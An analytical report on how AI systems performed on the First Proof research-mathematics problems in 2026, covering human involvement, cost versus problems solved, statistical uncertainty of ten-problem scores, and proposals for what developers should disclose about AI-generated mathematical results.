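OpenAI posted ten answers on 14 February, just after the organizers released theirs. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Within a week, the company withdrew one of the six, its answer to problem 2, after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The remaining five were its answers to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

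Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent that generates proofs and checks them before submitting them. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the agent solved problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. They emailed the answers to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline. On problem 8, only five of the seven experts they consulted rated the proof correct. The other two found no error but thought the proof left out too much detail.

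The two companies' lists share three problems and together cover eight of the ten. A headline could therefore have said that AI had solved eight research problems in a week, though no single system solved more than six. The Harvard Mathematics Department later gave a more cautious joint total of at least six, and noted that some solutions had been nearly impossible to vet.

OpenAI admitted that there was quite a lot of human involvement and that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that looked promising. After experts had read some of the proofs, the staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

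Google's staff pasted the problems into Aletheia and did not interact with it after that. However, they ran two versions and chose their preferred answer to each problem, and they acknowledged that this choice drew on their own expertise.

Observers disagreed about whether such help was allowed. The newsletter's editor, introducing Kolda's essay, called OpenAI's input "strictly against the rules". Feng and colleagues thought the rules did not seem to forbid experts from picking the best of several attempts, but that this could give a huge advantage unrelated to the AI's ability. Amateurs also took part, often with a person directing the AI. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes how one participant directed two copies of Claude for about 48 hours, using OpenAI's Codex as a checker.

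### Why the internal systems scored higher

Public models solved two problems, and the companies' own efforts solved five or six. Anyone who took the companies' results for what a subscriber could get that week would have overestimated it by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The gap could come from stronger models, more computation, or people choosing among answers. For Google, the published results allow a rough split:

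| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Two public models, best answer to each problem | 2 |
| Aletheia A, on the same base model as the public Deep Think | 4 |
| Aletheia B, on a base model from January | 5 |
| Aletheia, better answer of the two | 6 |

Aletheia A solved four problems, twice as many as the public models, without a stronger base model, unless Google had changed Deep Think since the organizers' test. The extra two presumably came from its checking procedure and additional computation. Feng and colleagues don't give dollar costs, but every problem took more computation than an Erdős problem that an earlier version had solved, and problem 7 took at least ten times as much as anything they had seen before.

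Choosing between the two versions then added about 1.5 of the six correct answers, since picking one at random for each problem would have given 4.5 on average. On these figures, Google could have produced the whole gap without a secret, stronger model. But a difference of one or two problems can easily be luck, so the split is only suggestive.

OpenAI's model, by contrast, was still in training. When a researcher first tried it, it solved problems 9 and 10, the same two as the public models. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including number 6 and, two days later, number 4. The model may have improved through training, but each new version also meant another attempt, and OpenAI's staff were learning which strategies to suggest. Running the first version again for the same number of attempts, with the same hints, would have separated the effect of training from the effects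 of extra attempts and better hints.

Differences in marking may also explain some of the gap. The organizers graded the public models' answers. Feng and colleagues relied on experts they had recruited to grade Aletheia's, and counted an answer as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. On problem 8, the public models handled the corners of a surface correctly but made a mistake when they joined the pieces. Abouzaid, who had set the problem, thought the mistake could be repaired with a lot of calculation. The experts who doubted Aletheia's proof objected to a similar step. If problem 8 doesn't count, Aletheia's score falls to five.

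### The organizers take over the testing

For the second batch, the organizers stopped relying on entrants' accounts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that they ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June, on servers they controlled. Each system received ten new problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them, with no human interaction and no limit on tokens. Entrants had to let First Proof publish their code, logs and answers.

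About 30 experts then graded the answers. Two or three of them read each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A proof with a mathematical gap passed only if the referee was so sure an expert could fix the gap that nobody would need to check the repair.

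The systems could use only publicly available models. This rule kept out Aletheia, as Wang (2026) pointed out in China Science Daily. OpenAI was the only large AI company to enter. The other three systems were harnesses, programs that call public models many times, compare their answers and send them back to the models to fix mistakes.

| System, June 2026 | Main model | Passes out of ten | Cost | Cost per pass |
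|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

The UCLA system cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and gave passing answers to the same number of problems, so a larger budget did not guarantee more passing answers. About 60% of ProofCouncil's cost went to three answers that did not pass, including $951 for problem 4, which no system solved.

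Technical faults also affected the scores. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. OpenAI's own entry solved that problem with the same model that ProofCouncil mainly used, so the organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too. The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run.

The referees caught errors that a casual reader would probably have missed. On problem 4, ChatGPT's proof followed immediately from a theorem it cited from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, ChatGPT treated a published result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, and the editors warned that a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

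Fixing a problem in advance doesn't always fix what counts as solving it. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds. The two mathematicians who set it had proved the inequality only for p up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved it for other values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the referees accepted its answer as correct and new. A stricter referee could have required a complete answer, which the two mathematicians didn't have either.

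The time people had needed to solve a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. The two mathematicians behind problem 6 had worked on the surrounding question for four or five months in all, and ChatGPT gave an essentially flawless proof for $11. Problem 4 had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work. According to Wang, Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Nature that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder but seemed further from anything in the literature. The three systems that solved problem 2 all adapted a proof that the problem's author had already published for a related question.

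The organizers had also screened the problems. In April, the contributors tried them on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. They discarded two other problems because an answer followed quickly from the literature. Working mathematicians would probably meet more easy questions than this list contains, so they might find the systems more useful than the scores suggest.

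From 17 June, First Proof also released a few separate problems for anyone to try. It didn't check the entries, but it asked participants for a complete transcript of their exchanges with the AI, including all human involvement, and a record of the resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens. With both, a reader can at least distinguish a proof that took a single $10 prompt from one that took a mathematician a week of prompting.

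### October's scores against cost

In the latest round, First Proof (2026) reported cost as well as the number of problems solved. It ran five systems on ten new problems between 2 and 5 October, again for up to 24 hours each. The problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, compared with eight in June. GPT-6 Astra, by then available to the public, solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which now used Astra along with other models, solved nine for $1,888. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none for about $2,000.

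Such results can be shown simply on a chart of cost against problems solved, as ARC Prize does for its puzzles. A buyer can ignore any system that costs more than another without solving more. In October that rules out Humanize and leaves a choice between Astra and ProofCouncil. Astra cost about $5 per solved problem and ProofCouncil $210. But ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra and cost $1,852 more, or $926 for each extra solution. A mathematician might gladly pay that for a proof, but would want to try Astra first.

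The comparison still doesn't show that ProofCouncil's method is the best use of the money. ProofCouncil's budget would have paid for about 52 runs of Astra on the whole list. Those runs might also have solved eight or nine problems, but someone would then have had to separate the correct proofs from the wrong ones. To test the method, First Proof would have to give both systems the same budget and have Astra choose its own final answers.

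Extra machinery around a model can also make it perform worse. MerLean also used Astra, together with a cheaper OpenAI model, but solved four problems, three fewer than Astra did alone. The remaining entry, Anthropic's Siege, solved three. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the scores for MerLean and Siege.

Siege declined to answer five of the problems and got three of the other five right. In this round, the referees' scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could lose points, while a missing one scored zero. For a user with no time to check proofs, a system that declines to answer when it is unsure may be more useful than one that solves a few more problems but is confidently wrong about the rest. The entrants also chose different settings. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), Astra ran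 at maximum reasoning effort and Siege's model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran at "high", so the scores aren't a clean comparison of the two companies' models.

First Proof counts two more correct answers each for ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model than in June. The comparison seems to credit ProofCouncil with June's problem 6, since its published verdicts include only six passes. The two rounds also used different problems, so some of the improvement could come from easier ones.

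### How little ten problems can show

A score of two out of ten suggests a success rate of 20%, but it fits a very wide range of rates. To find the range, one can ask how low the true rate could be before two or more successes would be a surprise, and how high before two or fewer would be. With the usual cut-off of 2.5% on each side, the answers are about 3% and 56%. Here k is the number of successes among ten problems and p is the true rate:

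P(k ≥ 2) = 2.5% when p ≈ 2.5%

P(k ≤ 2) = 2.5% when p ≈ 56%

The same method gives wide ranges for the other scores:

| Score | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |

These intervals assume that the problems are a random sample from a larger collection. The organizers did not choose them at random, so the intervals understate the uncertainty about research problems in general.

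Comparing two systems on the same problems is more informative than comparing their intervals, because the same luck in the choice of problems affects both. In February, Aletheia solved four problems that the public models had failed on, and the public models solved none that Aletheia had missed. If neither were better, each of the four would have been equally likely to go the other way, and the chance of all four going to Aletheia would be 1 in 16 (about 6%). For OpenAI's three extra problems, it would be 1 in 8. So the internal systems did solve more of those ten problems than the public ones, but the size of the gap could have been quite different on another ten.

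By the same reasoning, Astra's seven-problem lead over Humanize in October would be a 1 in 128 coincidence if the two were equally good, so Astra was almost certainly better at problems like these. First Proof went further and concluded that open-weight systems in general are far behind. That may well be right, since the referees also found Humanize's answers weaker than those of the leading model of December 2025. But the conclusion rests on a single harness, and MerLean's score shows that a harness can hold a good model back.

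A longer list of problems would narrow the intervals but would be hard to assemble and referee. A hundred problems at the same standard would require about 300 referees, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year. Tests that accept only Lean proofs don't need referees, so Adamczewski and Bloom could use 68 problems.

Their test also shows how much a score depends on the choice of problems. Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems for $36 in total. A pre-release version, with a budget of up to $300 per problem, solved two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős problems. Someone had already found a proof of at most 12 pages for every First Proof problem, but nobody knows whether most of the Erdős problems have a short proof. The First Proof score is more useful to a mathematician stuck on a routine lemma, and the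 Erdős score is more useful to one hoping to settle a famous conjecture.

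## What developers disclose and what they are asked to disclose

First Proof can report costs and failures because its organizers run the systems themselves. When a developer announces its own results, readers learn only what the developer chooses to tell them. On 29 September 2026 nine mathematicians published recommendations on what AI companies should disclose about mathematical results. OpenAI's October release, a week later, followed some of them.

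### The advisory group and its survey

The nine make up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). They are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. According to the group's website, it will advise any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics, but it has no power to make decisions at those companies.

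In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) traces the group to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a critical statement that nearly 8,000 mathematicians have endorsed. OpenAI responded to the statement by approaching some of the group's future members. Hairer writes that, apart from confidentiality requirements, the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. He also concedes that the nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians, and that companies can ignore their advice and will try to use whatever they say for publicity.

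AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated mathematics before it wrote *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), and received over 600 replies. The survey was about a specific case, presumably OpenAI's announcement on 21 September of more than 100 unlisted results. AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents chose to fill in an online form, so the survey doesn't show what most mathematicians want.

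Some companies test advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. AGMAI opens the document by saying that it does not endorse this practice and asking the companies to stop. The rest of the document is advice for companies that continue anyway.

### What the group asks for

If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI wants that person to follow the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Its more detailed requests are for results that the people who prompted the model do not understand. For each of these, the company should publish:

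- the name of the model
- the prompts
- the model's chain of thought, which the company may summarize
- the time taken
- the estimated cost of the computation

The company should also document how it came to use AI on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and report how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve.

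That last phrase leaves a loophole. Suppose a company tries 400 problems, solves 40, and afterwards decides that only 100 of the 360 failures were comparable in difficulty to the successes. It can then report 40 successes in 140 attempts, or 29%, when the true rate was 10%. It may do this in good faith, because a problem tends to look harder once a model has failed on it. The company can avoid the bias by counting every problem, or by rating their difficulty before it starts.

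"Time taken" is also ambiguous because it doesn't show how many agents ran at once. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours with about 10,000 agents running in parallel, but the same figure could describe one agent working for 88 hours. The cost estimate would distinguish the two cases. But AGMAI requests costs only for the results a company releases, so a company could meet every request without revealing what it spent on failures.

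### How OpenAI's October release compares

OpenAI wrote that it had "drawn on" the group's advice. Its announcement compares with the main requests as follows:

| Request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI called it important to continue |
| Name of the model | "Internal frontier model" |
| Prompts | None mentioned in the announcement |
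| Summarized chain of thought for each result | Ten summaries for 372 groups of results |
| Time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation |
| Number of failures | About 4,000 problems tried, with results on 372 |
| How the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| Formal proofs | Lean versions of many proofs, with more to come |
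| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looks into alternatives |

The number of problems tried, which OpenAI had left out in August, is the most useful of these disclosures. The ten summaries are less informative because they cover under 3% of the groups, and readers can't tell whether the model found the other results in similar ways.

Besides the average, readers need at least the computation used for each result, the spread across results, and the computation used on the roughly 3,600 problems without a result. OpenAI probably had much of this information already, because it needed the figures for individual results or their total to calculate the average, unless it worked from a sample.

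A week was little time to follow the group's detailed recommendations, especially for results the model had found before the recommendations came out. The short time could excuse poor exposition or missing citations, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out the prompts and computation figures, which a company would normally have in its logs.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected the next day that OpenAI had ignored the group's central premise. AHM also urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. AHM is right that OpenAI did not stop testing problems on internal models. However, AHM wrote most of its advice for companies that wouldn't stop, so OpenAI could reasonably draw on that advice. More disclosure would not have satisfied AHM, which denies that the release advances mathematics at all.

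The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the model's architecture or the failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, which follows from the number of problems tried. But he had a point about the procedure, because readers couldn't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly using feedback from Lean. If it depended on that feedback, its success is weaker evidence of what it can do in subjects where no program can check the answer.

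### Cost reporting in AI research

Academic researchers often leave out costs too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out parts of the research process, argues that cost is part of any claim about such a system, because one that beats its rival with a hundred parallel runs may simply be more expensive. A system can also use a lot of energy and achieve little. In one study the survey cites, four programs used small language models to fix software problems. The most energy-intensive program used about nine times as much energy as the least, and hardly any of the fixes worked.

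Ding and colleagues checked what the developers of 24 systems had released. The code was public for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They judged that 67% disclosed the number of attempts and how the developers had selected results. This last figure is unreliable, because when a second person checked ten systems from their abstracts, the two reviewers agreed on selection only 60% of the time.

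The survey ends with a checklist of eight disclosures for future papers, including the number of attempts together with the selection rule. Oddly, given the argument about cost, the checklist omits the cost of running the system. The closest item is the budget for tuning the baseline that the system has to beat.

For evidence on cost, Ding and colleagues rely on *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026). Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the audit after finding two reports whose scores for the same model on the same programming benchmark differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. After spending an afternoon on the reports, they still couldn't decide which to cite.

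They then examined the papers that introduced eight benchmarks for agents and four older tests in which a model simply answers questions. They scored each paper on five kinds of disclosure, including cost. A paper got full marks for cost if it gave token counts, a dollar amount at a stated price, or the running time.

All eight agent papers scored zero for disclosing cost. One gave an approximate number of calls to the model, but a call can use ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Across all five kinds of disclosure, the agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the older tests averaged 0.66. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They suspect that researchers leave out costs partly because agents are expensive to run and the figures would look bad.

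The audit is a small pilot, and one person did all the scoring. Because of a technical fault, the auditor scored two of the eight agent papers using only the abstract and the instructions in the code repository, and would have missed a cost figure elsewhere in those papers. The auditor found no cost figures in any of the eight, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 37% of such papers reporting costs. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and researchers who later used those benchmarks may have reported more.

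In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) use a format that combines information about a model, a benchmark and the test settings in one record. They applied it to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same thing, the developers had provided none of these settings and the outside testers had provided 16.6%.

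The settings include the maximum number of tokens and the reasoning setting, which affect how many resources a run can use but don't show how many it used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a template for reporting actual use, with fields for input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, running time, dollar cost and the source of the price.

### Reasons for withholding figures

Developers may have good reasons not to publish everything about a run. Someone who knows how many tokens a model generated and how much chip time it used can estimate the model's size and efficiency. Full reasoning logs could help a competitor train its own model. Ding and colleagues cite an index of developers' openness whose average score has fallen as commercial stakes have risen. Developers are most secretive about training data and computation.

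A summary would protect most of these secrets. Suppose OpenAI had published only this breakdown of its 372 results:

| Hours of ChatGPT Pro computation | Results |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | 200 |
| 1 to 5 | 140 |
| 5 to 20 | 30 |
| 20 to 100 | 2 |

These figures are invented but consistent with the real average of three hours. From them, readers would learn that the median was under an hour and that two results took at least 20 hours. A second column for the failures would show whether OpenAI usually gave up early. Readers could compare successes with failures without knowing how many chips or dollars the hours represent, so competitors would learn little about the model. Percentiles would work equally well.

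Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, as with the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld. Criminals can use the cost of finding an attack to judge whether it is worth trying, and the running time may reveal something about the method. The companies could still publish how many algorithms their models attacked and how many withstood the attacks, although even that might identify the broken ones if the models attacked only a few. Disclosure rules for mathematics should therefore not apply automatically to cryptography. Ding and colleagues cite Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends on the field.

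Dollar costs soon go out of date, as ARC Prize's estimates for o3 did, and developers might also object to disclosing them for that reason. Token counts don't go out of date, so if a developer publishes the tokens, the price and the date, readers can recalculate the cost later. An old cost figure also remains useful for comparing successes with failures from the same period.

An attempt can be hard to define, as when OpenAI tried successive versions of a model on First Proof's February problems. Suppose a developer runs five versions of a model twice on each of ten problems. It could report 10, 50 or 100 attempts, depending on whether it counts each problem, each version tried on a problem, or each run. The total computation is the same however attempts are counted, so a developer that can't settle on a definition can report that total and the number of problems.

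Collecting the data need not take much work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two open-source agent programs so that they save a record after every run. A system of thousands of agents would need more code, and no program can record the hours an expert spent thinking about the next prompt. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared format for test results and programs that convert existing logs into it. The format accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing, so developers can publish even partial data.

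A developer may fear looking worse than its competitors. If one company reports 3,600 failures and another reports only successes, a careless reader will prefer the second. A shared rule like First Proof's solves this for everyone who accepts it, but companies can refuse.

### A minimum disclosure

The table below combines the proposals and adds two items missing from all of them: a separate figure for spending on failures, and the spread of computation. It leaves out the model's architecture, its training costs and raw logs because developers have the strongest reasons to keep these secret, and readers can judge where a result falls in a model's range without them.

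| What to disclose | Wrong inference it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version, and the dates of the runs | "Customers can already get results like this" | Name from AGMAI, dates from Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
| How and when the developer chose the problems | "The system would do as well on any problem in the field" | AGMAI, with the date added |
| Every problem tried, and what counted as solving it | "Ten successes mean a high success rate" | Extends AGMAI's request for comparable failures |
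| Attempts per problem, and the rule for choosing which to publish | "One attempt by a user will go as well as the published one" | Ding and colleagues |
| The cap on each attempt, and why failed attempts ended | "The system can't solve this", when it hit a low cap or a software fault | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
| Total computation, with failures listed separately | "A success costs only as much as the run that produced it" | Total from Moghadasi and Ghaderi, failures added |
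| Median, 90th percentile and maximum computation, for successes and failures | "The average shows what a typical result took, or the most effort the system can use" | Added |
| The unit, price and date behind each cost figure | "The effort rose tenfold", when only the assumed price did | Moghadasi and Ghaderi, with the date added |
| Prompts, and every point where people stepped in | "The system needed no expert help" | Prompts from AGMAI, human involvement from Ding and colleagues |
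| Which claims a computer or an expert has checked | "The attached Lean code proves the main theorem" | Extends AGMAI's request for formalization status |
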